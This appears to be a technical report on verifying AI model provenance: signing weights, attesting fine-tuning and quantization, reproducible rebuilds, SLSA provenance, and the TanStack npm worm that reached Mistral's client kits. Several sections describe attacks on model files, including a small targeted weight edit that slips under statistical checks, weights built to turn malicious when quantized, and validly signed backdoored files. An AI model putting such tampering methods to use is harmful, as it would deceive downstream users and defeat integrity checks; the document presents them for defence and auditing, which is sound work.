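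| Method | What the developer must protect | What the receiver needs | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | A private key | The public key, from a trusted source | No outside service | No name attached, and a lost key is hard to replace |
| Certificate | A private key | The certificate it trusts and the expected name | Fits a company that already issues certificates | A stolen key still works until receivers learn of the theft |
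| Keyless, through Sigstore | A login or an automated workflow | The expected identity and login service | No long-lived key, and a public log entry | Relies on Sigstore's services and publishes the identity |

Sigstore recommends keyless signing by default, which is good advice for a developer that releases weights to the public. A workflow identity is usually better than an employee's email address because it stays valid when staff change and ties the signature to an automated process. The reference program accepts workflow identities from GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud and Buildkite.

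CoSAI supports short-lived certificates by citing the 2020 SolarWinds attack as an example of what leaked signing keys allow. This is a poor example because the attackers inserted their code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company's own process then signed the result. With keyless signing, that process would have signed the code too.

According to Kliukovkin, certificates and keys make more sense when customers run models on networks with no internet connection, because keyless verification has to reach Sigstore's public services. The log proof stored in the bundle reduces that need, but the receiver still has to obtain Sigstore's public keys and keep them up to date. A developer that chooses a long-lived key can at least store it in a hardware device that performs the signing, which the reference program supports through the standard PKCS #11 interface.

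A public log records who made each signature and when, and a laboratory may not want competitors to see how often it signs unreleased models. The program also supports private Sigstore services, so the laboratory can run one for internal work and use the public service for releases.

### Signing after training and again at publication

NVIDIA signs its models after training, optimization and packaging, just before publishing them, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The signature therefore covers exactly the files that customers download, including the model card and licence, which may not exist when training ends. It does not show whether the weights were changed before signing.

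If the training system signs the weights as it saves them, the signature can reveal tampering between then and release. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites an insider attack in which an intern sabotaged models at ByteDance. The signature can't reveal tampering that happened before it was made.

With both signatures, the developer can compare the digests in the two manifests. In the worked example, the ten safetensors digests should match. If one differs, that file changed between the two signings. If the laboratory converts the weights between signings, it also needs a signed record of the conversion to link the two sets of digests.

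Signing twice also makes an attack harder. Someone who takes over the release team's login can sign altered weights for publication, but those weights will not match the manifest that the training system signed. Outsiders benefit only if they check both signatures, which requires the developer to publish them.

The extra signature takes some computing time. Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes 34 seconds to save and up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU. Their system hashes the weights on the GPUs that already hold them, and was up to 269 times as fast as the CPU in their tests. A developer that signs every checkpoint of a large model may need a similar system, but one that signs only the final weights probably does not.

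### Attaching further claims

The signed manifest identifies the files, but a buyer will also want to know what went into the model and how well it performs. The simplest way to attach this information, which already works, is for the developer to put a document such as a model card in the folder before computing the digests. The manifest then covers the document along with the other files, which ties it to one exact set of weights.

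Claims about a model can also go in a separate attestation that names the release's root digest as its subject. This suits claims that are made later or by someone else, such as an outside evaluator, because the original signature doesn't have to change. OMS also reserves space for extra claims inside the signature, but in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues described support for this as still to come. In the version of the reference program released that October, signed model card data was still only planned.

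#### Bills of materials

Developers can write an AI bill of materials in CycloneDX or SPDX. CycloneDX's ML-BOM lists a model's components (Liu and Tsai, 2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*), and SPDX added an AI profile in version 3.0 to document a model's origin, training data and dependencies. A standard format does not make the document trustworthy. C2PA, a standard best known for recording the origin of photographs and videos, also covers AI models. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* warns that SPDX 2.3 files are unsigned, so an attacker can rewrite their contents, including the checksums. A developer should therefore sign the bill of materials or include it in the manifest.

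Missing information is a bigger problem, because a signature on an incomplete AI bill of materials identifies the signer but does not fill the gaps. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, report that AI bills of materials are not yet widely adopted and are hard to generate or audit because required data is missing. They surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in software. Time pressure and technical complexity contributed to incomplete documentation, and the two groups disagreed about where the important details belong.

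#### Dataset provenance

C2PA's guidance shows how to describe a dataset with a top-level manifest that gives the address and digest of every file. Gan and Ghodsi cite research showing that attackers can buy an expired web domain and replace the training data it hosted. The digests would expose such a replacement. The guidance also suggests separate lists for the training, test and evaluation data, so that others can check statistically whether the developer picked a convenient test set. One of its sample manifests uses SHA-1, which researchers have broken, so developers should not copy it unchanged.

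For a model released in several versions, C2PA recommends that each published checkpoint record the previous checkpoint and the data used since. This lets users see that two versions came from the same starting point.

#### Evaluation results

A signed evaluation claim should name the root digest of the whole release, not only the weights. In Fogel and colleagues' experiment, the same weights scored 90% or 15% depending on the template and the user's message. A score attached to the weights alone would seem to apply to both cases.

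The claim also needs enough detail for someone to contradict it. Suppose the laboratory attests that its release averaged 82% over five runs of version 2 of a public 1,000-question test, with scores ranging from 81% to 83%. An outsider who repeats the test with the same settings and gets 82.4% has supported the claim. A result of 74% means either the claim or the outsider's setup is wrong. If the laboratory gives only the average, nobody can tell whether a result of 80% is a discrepancy or normal variation.

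#### What a stranger could check

The table assumes that the weights are public and the signature is valid.

| Claim | What a stranger can check | What the stranger must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | That the listed components exist and match their digests | That the list is complete |
| Provenance of public datasets | The digest of each data file | That the developer trained on this data and no other |
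| Provenance of private datasets | That the signed list has not changed | Everything on the list |
| Score on a public test | The score, by repeating the test | That the developer did not train on the questions |
| Score on a private test | Who signed the result | The score |
| Model card | Facts such as file format, size and public test scores | The account of training, and any limits the developer knows about |

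### Who signs models now

CoSAI describes three maturity levels for model signing. At level 1, a developer signs the model as an opaque set of files, which protects its integrity and identifies its signer. At level 2, signatures also connect a model to the models and other components it depends on. Level 3 adds structured attestations about how the developer made the model and what properties it has, so that organisations can enforce their policies automatically. The release procedure above reaches level 1, and so do the public signatures from IBM and NVIDIA, since they cover files and signers but not training.

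NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption. It says it has signed all NVIDIA-published models on NGC since March 2025 and claims to have been the first major hub to do so. However, the security documentation for its enterprise software says only that the company has started signing models and aims eventually to sign them all. Customers can check whether a particular model is signed by looking for the "Signed" badge on its page or at the signed-version column in NGC's command-line listing.

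It is harder to establish how far other hubs and developers have adopted signing. When Sigstore launched version 1.0 of the program in 2025, it named Hugging Face and Kaggle as hubs that could integrate signing. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop OMS, said Google was at the prototype stage. In July 2026, Kliukovkin still cited NVIDIA as the example of real adoption by producers and noted that the check at the serving end remained manual. Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files on Hugging Face as of April 2026 and found that parts such as templates largely lacked guarantees of origin.

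None of these sources reports how many models on Hugging Face or Kaggle are signed, or describes what open-weight developers such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek do at release. A buyer therefore has to check each release for a signature file and a published signing identity. A "verified" label on a hub account is not a substitute, because it applies to the account, not the files.

Users may not be asking for signatures either. Ajibode and colleagues asked both groups to rate ten kinds of information for choosing a model, and signatures were not among them. Only 12.5% of the users rated a known organisation behind the model as critical, compared with 40.3% for the model's size and 37.5% for its documentation. The market is unlikely to reward careful producers in the way CoSAI expects while so few users consider the publisher critical.

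## Attestations for models altered after release

The laboratory signs its weights, but the hospital's application runs different files. The specialist firm fine-tunes the weights and the volunteer quantizes the result, and each step changes the files' digests. The laboratory's signature covers only the digests in its own manifest, so verification fails on both altered models, just as it would if an attacker had changed the files. The laboratory saw neither alteration, so it could not honestly attest to either.

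LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, which a firm can distribute as a separate file. The laboratory's signature on the original weights still verifies, but it doesn't cover the adapter, which changes the model's answers. A buyer who checks only the original weights could easily mistake the whole model for the laboratory's work.

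Whoever alters a model therefore has to sign a new claim about the result. CoSAI describes this as extending the model's lineage, the record of which model came from which. The claim should give:

- the parent's digest, ideally the root digest of the whole release;
- the recipe, such as the training settings, or the number of bits used for each part of the model;
- the other inputs, such as the fine-tuning dataset, each with its digest;
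- the tools, meaning the programs used, their versions and how somebody compiled them.

In its guidance, C2PA asks for the parent model and the fine-tuning dataset, and treats an adapter the same way as a fully fine-tuned model. These details are enough to trace where a model came from, but not to repeat the fine-tuning.

### The chain of digests

The table shows the claims for the hospital's model, with invented digests cut to four characters. The volunteer signs twice because a full-precision GGUF file has to be created before llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for making and running GGUF files, can quantize the model.

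| Signer | Artifact and digest | Parent | Other inputs | Recipe and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Original weights, 7a1f | None | Training data, if the laboratory lists it | Training program and settings |
| Specialist firm | Fine-tuned weights, 52c8 | 7a1f | Clinical notes, e903 | Training settings, program versions, type of GPU |
| Volunteer | Full-precision GGUF file, b4d6 | 52c8 | None | Conversion program and version |
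| Volunteer | Quantized GGUF file, 0e7b | b4d6 | Calibration file, 91aa | Bits used for each part, llama.cpp release, compiler settings |

The vendor computes the digest of the file it holds, 0e7b, finds the volunteer's claim about that digest and reads the parent's digest, b4d6, from it. It repeats this for each parent until it reaches 7a1f, which it looks up in the laboratory's signed manifest. If a digest has no matching claim, the vendor knows which party to ask. If the laboratory finds a fault in 7a1f, anyone who can search the claims can also find the models made from it.

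An unbroken chain can still be false. The volunteer could quantize some other model, or quantize the right one and then edit a few weights, and still enter b4d6 as the parent. Signing only the quantized file would be weaker still because, as Liu and Tsai point out, a cheat can sign a backdoored file just as validly as an honest volunteer signs a good one. The specialist firm's signature doesn't help, because it covers the weights before quantization and not the quantized file. To link the two, somebody has to repeat the quantization from the signed source and check that the result has the same digest as the volunteer's file.

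### How many quantized models an outsider can re-derive

Liu and Tsai measured how often publishers disclose enough for this. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each, preferably in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format, and looked for four things:

- the full-precision source;
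- the calibration file, if the publisher used one (it records which weights matter most on a sample of text, so that the program can store those more accurately);
- the version of the quantizing program;
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, its settings and the type of processor behind the copy of the program that did the work.

None of the 198 repositories recorded all four. In 148, the source and any calibration file were available, and only the record of the program version and build environment was missing. The GGUF format has no field for either, so a publisher can disclose them only elsewhere, such as in the model card. Nineteen cards gave the llama.cpp release and one listed some of the build settings, but none gave the compiler or the type of processor.

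The result of 0 out of 198 describes what publishers disclose. The files may still be reproducible, and Liu and Tsai went on to reproduce several. They tried to re-derive a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four Qwen models from a publisher who discloses more than most, using the publisher's full-precision files, calibration files and llama.cpp release numbers. Following the model cards alone, they matched one file out of eight. After adding two settings that the cards leave out, they matched seven of the eight on x86 processors (Intel and AMD) and five on arm64 (which includes Apple's recent Macs).

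| Files | Model card alone | Both settings, x86 | Both settings, arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen3.5 models, 4-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Three Qwen3.5 models, 8-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

One of the missing settings is the precision of each tensor (a table of weights). "Q4_K_M" names a preset, but the publisher had stored some tensors at a higher precision than the preset does. For the smallest model, Liu and Tsai matched none of the 23 published versions when they used only the preset names, but matched all 23 once they used the publisher's precision for each tensor, which is listed in the header of each published file. For a 4-bit version of one of IBM's Granite models, 263 of 363 tensors matched at first, and all 363 matched after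 the same change.

The other setting is floating-point contraction, which controls whether a processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and works out 1.3 × 1.8 + 0.22. If it rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition, it gets 2.5, but if it rounds only at the end, it gets 2.6. When llama.cpp quantizes a model, it searches for the scale that stores each small block of weights most accurately. A tiny rounding difference can change which scale it picks, so the program writes different numbers into the file.

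The build environment can change the result of quantization. Liu and Tsai quantized the same source file on two computers with llama.cpp's default settings, and the outputs differed for three of four formats. With floating-point contraction off, all four matched. Turning it off had no measurable effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with contraction off and 10.744 with the default settings, a difference within the noise. A proposal to turn contraction off in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026. When people rebuild ordinary software, many of the leftover differences are details such as timestamps, which a checker can strip out, but here the differences are in the weights.

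The environment also explains the files that still failed. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B came from an older llama.cpp release, which tailors its code to the processor that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and none matched. On arm64, two of the 8-bit files differed in a single tensor, where the two processor families store blocks of zeros differently.

Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate a calibration file from the same text and the same llama.cpp release. None of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but it was enough to change 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized file. The volunteer therefore has to publish the calibration file itself, not just a link to the text.

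### Why a near match is not enough

If honest rebuilds differ slightly, the vendor might accept a file that nearly matches. Liu and Tsai tested how much tampering this would let through. Changing a stored 4-bit value by one step usually moves the weight about 20 times as far as an honest rounding difference, so a statistical test can catch tampering if there is enough of it. But in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a vendor who allowed for all the honest variation Liu and Tsai measured could miss about two million such changes scattered at random.

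An attacker who chooses the changes carefully needs far fewer of them. Liu and Tsai edited a single row of the table that links the model's internal state to words, and kept every edit below the threshold of their test. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried. Comparing digests exactly would have caught all of these edits, so they recommend making legitimate rebuilds identical instead of trying to tell legitimate differences from malicious ones.

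### Recording every input and recomputing the result

In Liu and Tsai's proposed procedure, whoever quantizes a model signs a manifest of everything that went into the file, including the digest of the source weights, the precision of each tensor, the digest of the calibration file, the build environment, and parts other than weights, such as the tokenizer and chat template. Independent rebuilders repeat the quantization and publish signed results in a transparency log, whether or not the digests match. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false claim, as long as honest rebuilds all produce the same file.

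SLSA's provenance format already has general fields that could hold the calibration file and the build settings, so producers would not need a new format to record them. But none of the signing and attestation specifications that Liu and Tsai examined requires the calibration file as an input, or a description of the environment that would let somebody else recreate it.

The scheme is most useful to the many receivers who lack the time or equipment to repeat the quantization, because they could look up the rebuilders' results.

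Re-derivation can't show that the inputs were good. Liu and Tsai cite a published attack in which an attacker prepares full-precision weights that behave normally but turn malicious when quantized. An honest quantization of those weights reproduces the malicious file exactly, so every digest matches. The manifest also identifies the calibration file, but a dishonest volunteer could have designed that file to do harm. So the vendor still has to test how the quantized model behaves.

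So far, Liu and Tsai have tested the method only with llama.cpp, which quantizes on CPUs. Methods that quantize on GPUs, such as GPTQ and AWQ, may not give repeatable results. For those, Liu and Tsai suggest hardware attestation that an approved program ran on the stated inputs.

### Checking a random sample

Re-deriving a whole model takes time, and a rebuilder might prefer to check a random sample. Suppose a quantized file has 1,000,000 units (small blocks of weights) and a cheating volunteer has changed 1,000 of them. Each random check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a changed unit, so it misses with probability 0.999. The chance that *k* checks all miss is about 0.999^*k*, which is close to e^(−*k*/1,000). To detect the cheating 95% of the time, the rebuilder needs this to fall to 0.05:

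*k* = 1,000 × ln(1/0.05) = 1,000 × 2.996 ≈ 3,000

About 3,000 checks are therefore enough, or 0.3% of the file. In general, the number needed is about (*N*/*m*) × ln(1/*δ*), where *N* is the number of units, *m* the number changed and *δ* the acceptable chance of missing the change. The sample has to grow quickly when the volunteer changes less:

| Units changed, out of 1,000,000 | Checks needed for 95% detection | Share of the file |
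|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | About 29,500 | 3% |
| 10 | About 259,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 950,000 | 95% |

(The last two figures are below what the formula gives because a rebuilder never needs to check the same unit twice.)

A careful attacker would be near the bottom of the table, because editing a single row of weights changes only a few units. Sampling also saves less than it seems to, because the rebuilder has to confirm that the source weights behind each sampled unit are the signed ones. If the signature covers a single digest of the whole source file, the rebuilder has to download the entire file, which is about 14 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters. Liu and Tsai conclude that full re-derivation is better wherever possible.

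### Whether anyone can repeat fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is harder to repeat than quantization because small rounding differences build up over many steps. Cesarano and Monperrus consider repetition useless for training in general, and they are right about finished models with ordinary records. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that careful settings can make training repeatable on one platform with one software release, but that exact results are not generally guaranteed across GPU types or training framework versions.

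Developers can get around this if they plan for it before training starts. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose entire training run gives identical results on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. The developers published the training data and a checkpoint every 100 steps, so anyone can rerun any step and compare the results. However, the main calculations ran several times slower than in a standard setup.

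Fine-tuning is a smaller job than training a model from scratch, and *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tests a way to audit it that takes less computation. The firm doing the fine-tuning records a digest at every step and regularly saves the complete state of the run, including the adapter's weights, the training algorithm's running averages, the state of the random number generator and the position in the dataset. The auditor chooses random steps to check only after the firm has sealed these records so that it can't change them. The auditor then restores the nearest saved state, reruns the steps from there and compares the results bit for bit.

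Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 LoRA steps on matching hardware and software, using models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched. In a separate 100-step run, they planted three kinds of cheating. A random audit caught a false report that listed the size of an update as zero when the recomputed size was about 0.085. The audit stopped there, after 145 seconds, while the training itself took 363 seconds. Making the training repeatable slowed it by 13% to 50% on models of this size, depending on the length of the training texts.

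An audit that checks only a few training steps can easily miss a few bad ones. In a run of 200 steps, checking ten at random finds a single bad step 5% of the time and at least one of ten bad steps about 41% of the time. Xia and colleagues tried to improve on this by focusing on steps with unusual statistics. In tests on a smaller model, this reduced the work of an audit by 49% and 67% in two cases of altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% when updates were skipped. They also set the number of checks using their knowledge of the planted cheats, which a real auditor would not have.

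Passing the audit shows that the checked steps agree with the firm's records. It doesn't cover the rest of the run or show that the training data was harmless. In the hospital's chain it also raises a privacy problem, because the auditor has to see the batches of clinical notes. The obvious choice is an auditor who already has permission to read them, such as the data supplier. Two other designs disclose less:

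- *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) has the provider commit to digests during fine-tuning, after which a secure processor recomputes selected parts of the calculation. The weights can stay private, but the customer has to trust the processor.
- *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let somebody confirm that a calculation was correct without seeing its private inputs. Each proof refers to digests of the dataset, the starting model and the finished one. Generating the proofs adds to the cost of training.

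### What a receiver can ask for when nobody can repeat the fine-tuning

If the specialist firm saved no training states, nobody can replay its run, but the vendor can still reduce what it has to take on trust. It should at least get the signed claim with the parent's digest, the dataset's digest, the settings and the tools. If the firm used LoRA, the vendor should also ask for the adapter as a separate file. It can then check the original weights against the laboratory's signature and merge the adapter itself, by multiplying the adapter's small matrices together, scaling the result and adding it to the original weights. The adapter could still be harmful, but it would be the only part of the weights that the vendor has to trust the firm about. In the contract for the next version, the vendor can require repeatable training, saved states and a right to audit.

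The vendor may also doubt that the firm started from the laboratory's model. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) proposes a test that examines the models themselves. A trusted authority, such as a model hub that already holds certified copies, uses a set of probe data to judge whether one model descends from another. The authority may not be able to confirm that the probe data it receives was used in fine-tuning, although substitutes with similar content worked about as well. A positive result supports the firm's claim about the parent model but does not show what else the firm did to it.

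### The IETF draft on lifecycle attestation

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes putting all these links into a single format, a chain of five signed records covering the training data, the model's weights, quantization, deployment and each individual output. Every record after the first contains the digest of the one before it, so a verifier can start from a model's output and work back to the training data.

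The quantization record names the source weights and their signature, the method, the digest of the quantized file, and the quantizing program and its digest. It also lists each layer's quantization error, meaning how far the layer's weights moved, and verifiers should reject a file if the errors exceed a set limit. This would catch clumsy tampering, but Liu and Tsai note that a small targeted edit like theirs would get through. The limit would also do little against weights prepared to turn malicious when quantized, because the quantization is done correctly and the errors would look normal. Liu and Tsai add that the draft doesn't require the calibration file, and that the program's digest identifies the program but doesn't show how to build an equivalent one on another machine.

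The March 2026 version also fits the hospital's chain poorly. Its record for model weights refers to the training data but has no field for a parent model, so the specialist firm would have nowhere to name the laboratory's weights. Its procedure for checking the full chain goes from deployment to weights to training data and skips quantization.

The draft has no official standing. Sharif, who works for CyberSecAI, submitted it as an individual, and the "Standards Track" label on its first page shows only the status he is seeking. The IETF describes such drafts as working documents that are valid for at most six months and should be cited only as work in progress. The first version expired on 2 October 2026, and Sharif had submitted a second in August. A supplier that claims to follow "the IETF standard" for model attestations is at best following a proposal, and a buyer should ask which version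 the supplier uses and which of the records it signs.

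## Attestations for the software packages around a model

The vendor in the hospital's chain could trace its quantized weights back to the laboratory and still ship a compromised product, because its application also needs libraries that load and run the model. If it uses a hosted model as well, it needs a client kit, the library a model company supplies for calling its service. The vendor normally packs the application and everything it needs to run into a single image, called a container. Malicious code in any of these parts could read patient records, and the signature on the weights would still verify.

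Most libraries come from package registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A maintainer builds the package, turning source code into an installable file, and uploads it. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with Debian, a Linux distribution that builds packages on its own machines. Maintainers on npm and PyPI can build packages anywhere, so the registries have no authoritative record of how they made the files.

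Many projects build on a hosted platform such as GitHub Actions, which runs a script, called a workflow, that is stored with the source code. The platform can record which source goes in and which file comes out, so under the production rule the main attestation for a package comes from the platform, not the developer.

### Build provenance and the SLSA levels

SLSA calls this attestation build provenance. Its subject is the digest of the finished package, and its content identifies the platform, the build process and the main inputs. SLSA's *Build* defines levels according to how hard the provenance is to fake:

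- Build Level 1: the platform automatically generates provenance, which may be unsigned or incomplete. This helps to catch mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong version of the source, but SLSA calls it trivial to forge.
- Build Level 2: a hosted platform generates and signs the provenance. A receiver who checks it can detect tampering after the build.
- Build Level 3: the platform also stops builds from influencing one another, even within one project, and keeps the signing secrets away from the steps that the developer writes. This protects against tampering during the build.

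Level 2 helps protect against stolen passwords. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) cites a 2021 attack on ua-parser-js, a package with more than 7 million weekly downloads, in which an attacker got into the maintainer's account and published malicious versions. An intruder who uploads a file from a laptop can't easily produce provenance that points to the project's own repository and workflow, so a receiver who expects such provenance would refuse the file.

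The level depends on the platform and how the project uses it. A valid signature on the provenance does not establish the level, so the receiver has to know what the builder guarantees. Provenance for the vendor's container covers only the vendor's own build. The packages inside came from other builds, and each package needs its own provenance.

Suppliers sometimes quote levels from the original version of SLSA, which had a single scale from 1 to 4. Version 1.0 dropped the requirements for source code to concentrate on builds, and version 1.2 restored them as a separate Source Track with levels up to 4 (SLSA, 2025). The Build Track has no Level 4, so a buyer whose supplier claims "SLSA Level 4" should ask which track and version the claim refers to.

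### What failed at TanStack

On 11 May 2026, attackers who had taken over TanStack's release process published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). VentureBeat reported that one of the packages gets 12.7 million downloads a week. The malicious code stole credentials from developers' machines and build systems, then used them to publish infected versions of other packages. This worm, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, spread to more than 170 packages.

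The infected packages included client kits from Mistral AI, a French model developer. Journal du Net's *Supply chain attack* reports that the infected versions were available for just over three hours, after the worm reached a Mistral developer's machine through the TanStack packages. Mistral said that the malware in its JavaScript kits could not run because a file was missing, but the malware in the Python version worked.

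SLSA's analysis describes valid attestations only for the 84 TanStack versions. The Mistral releases came through a developer's machine, so they may have had no provenance. In that case, if Mistral normally published with provenance, a receiver who required it could have refused them.

TanStack's attestations correctly identified GitHub's hosted platform, the TanStack repository and the project's release workflow. The failure was in the build's isolation. An outsider's code reached the release build through a cache (a store of files that builds reuse) and could then use the project's own signing identity. The production rule requires the platform to record the build and the project to control it, and the project had lost control.

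#### Whether the attack defeated Level 3

On the day of the attack, Kurmi (2026), a researcher at the security company StepSecurity, wrote that the packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. He described the worm as the first documented on npm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) repeated the claim, and VentureBeat wrote that every malicious version had such an attestation.

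SLSA replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. SLSA has an interest in defending its own levels, but its specification supports this claim. Level 3 requires a platform to prevent one build from tampering with another's cache and to keep signing secrets out of reach of the build steps, and neither condition held here. The press reports had treated a valid signature as proof of Level 3.

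The correction offers only limited reassurance. To reach Level 3 on GitHub, developers currently have to run the build through a shared workflow that they did not write, which shifts trust to whoever controls that workflow. The misconfigured workflow that first let the attackers in is outside SLSA's scope. SLSA also concedes that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted builder can still produce provenance that passes. StepSecurity similarly said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* that provenance confirms which pipeline produced a package, so the two sides disagree more about the label than about what provenance can prove.

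#### Which checks would have caught it

| Check on a malicious TanStack version | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Signature and digest | Pass |
| Expected builder, repository and workflow | Pass |
| Review of the source code | Pass, because the malicious code was not part of the reviewed source |
| Builder meets Level 3 | Fail, but so would honest TanStack versions with the same provenance |
| Outcome of the build run | Alarm: the runs ended in failure, yet packages appeared |
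| Comparison with the previous version | Alarm: a new, heavily obfuscated 2.3 MB file |
| Independent rebuild from the same source | Alarm: the rebuilt package would differ |

Standard SLSA tools don't check whether a build run succeeded. According to SLSA, an alert on packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. However, the runs failed only because the malware accidentally broke the project's tests, so a more careful attacker would not have triggered the alert.

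TanStack had no internal alert of this kind. InfoQ reports that outside researchers spotted the malicious versions in about 20 minutes, and that TanStack admitted the attack could have gone unnoticed for far longer if the tests had not broken. Waiting a day or so before installing a new version gives outside researchers time to find malicious code, but it also delays urgent security fixes.

Some of the harm fell on companies that had installed the packages, including Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the damage was limited to the company's GitHub environment, with no unauthorized access to customers' production systems. The company also hired the security firm Mandiant to do an independent audit.

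TanStack has since removed the unsafe workflow settings, emptied its caches and pinned the third-party components of its workflows to exact versions. The same kind of attack still worked elsewhere. In August 2026, attackers published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). A vendor should therefore treat missing provenance as a reason to refuse a package that normally has it, but should still run other checks when the provenance is valid.

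### Who vouches for the builder and the source

According to SLSA, the receiver at Level 2 is trusting each developer, because anyone who can influence a project's pipeline can compromise its build. At Level 3, the receiver trusts the platform instead. A package's maintainers cannot vouch for how well the platform separates its customers' builds, so that claim has to come from the platform's operator or somebody who has examined the platform. The vendor needs a list of the builders it accepts and the level it has confirmed for each.

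Build provenance links a package to a particular version of the source code, but it doesn't show whether that code is any good. SLSA's Source Track assigns this part of the evidence to the source control system, the service that stores the code and its history, such as GitHub or GitLab. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels:

- Source Level 1: the organisation keeps its code in a version control system.
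- Source Level 2: the system preserves the full history and issues an attestation for each new version, recording who made the change, when, and which controls applied.
- Source Level 3: the system continuously enforces the organisation's own rules, for example that every change must pass certain tests.
- Source Level 4: two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch, the line of code from which the project makes its releases.

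The system can confirm that two people approved a change, but not that they read it carefully. The claims don't cover code written before the project joined the scheme. If the organisation switches a control off for a while, it has to start that control's record again. SLSA standardises only the summary that receivers see, and leaves each source control system to design its own detailed attestations.

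Source Level 4 would probably not have stopped the TanStack releases, because the malicious code bypassed the reviewed source. It helps more when an attacker takes over one maintainer's account and tries to add malicious code to the repository, because a second person must approve the change. The vendor needs evidence about both the source and the build, which a trusted verifier can combine into one signed summary.

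### What independent rebuilders add

Independent rebuilders, like those proposed for quantized models, can also rebuild a package from source on their own machines, so the vendor doesn't have to rely on the original platform alone. The vendor can install the rebuilt copy, which avoids any problem in the original pipeline, or compare it with the original. For the compromised TanStack versions, a comparison would have shown a difference, because a clean rebuild would not have contained the malicious file.

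Solarin and colleagues measured how often outsiders can do this. They studied npm, PyPI, Crates.io (for the Rust language) and RubyGems (for Ruby). As of May 2026, they took the latest release of 34,005 packages and tried to rebuild each one automatically, using only information available through the registry, the linked source repository and any provenance. A rebuild counted as a match if it met one of three standards:

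1. Every byte was identical.
2. The files inside were identical, although details of the archive such as timestamps differed.
3. The only other differences were in a fixed list of files and fields that do not run, such as package descriptions.

Solarin and colleagues surveyed the registries and found provenance for only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Their sample of 34,005 packages can't be used to estimate adoption, because they deliberately included 16,005 with provenance to have enough to study. For Crates.io, they counted the registry's records of releases published directly from a build platform as provenance. The survey counts an abandoned package the same as one with millions of users, so it doesn't show what share of downloads has provenance. Even so, a vendor that refused every package without provenance would lose access to most of each registry.

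The table shows the results for packages without provenance. The third column of figures multiplies the first two.

| Registry | Rebuild finished | Finished rebuilds that matched | All attempts that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | About 65% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | About 27% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | About 32% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | About 56% |

The main obstacle was finding the exact version of the source code behind a release. Crates.io did best because its packages contain that information. Randomness in the builds was a much smaller problem. When Solarin and colleagues built a package twice in their own environment, the two copies were identical in at least 93% of cases in every registry.

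Packages with provenance did much better. On npm, about 53% of rebuild attempts matched, compared with 27% for packages without it. Most of the advantage came from the projects themselves, which tend to have more predictable build and release practices. When Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages with and without the information in the provenance, using it raised the match rate by only 1.5 percentage points on npm and 3.6 on PyPI, and lowered it slightly on RubyGems.

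Provenance does not record enough to repeat a build. Solarin and colleagues examined 134 packages whose rebuilds were not byte-identical and found 185 causes. The most common was a difference in the versions of build tools or other packages. In one example, the maintainer used version 3.2.3 of the tool Cython, while the rebuild used 3.2.6 and produced different files. Other packages contained files that the project's workflow had created or changed during the release. Provenance can also record the wrong source. Some workflows edit the code after the run starts and publish the edited version, but the provenance records the version that triggered the run.

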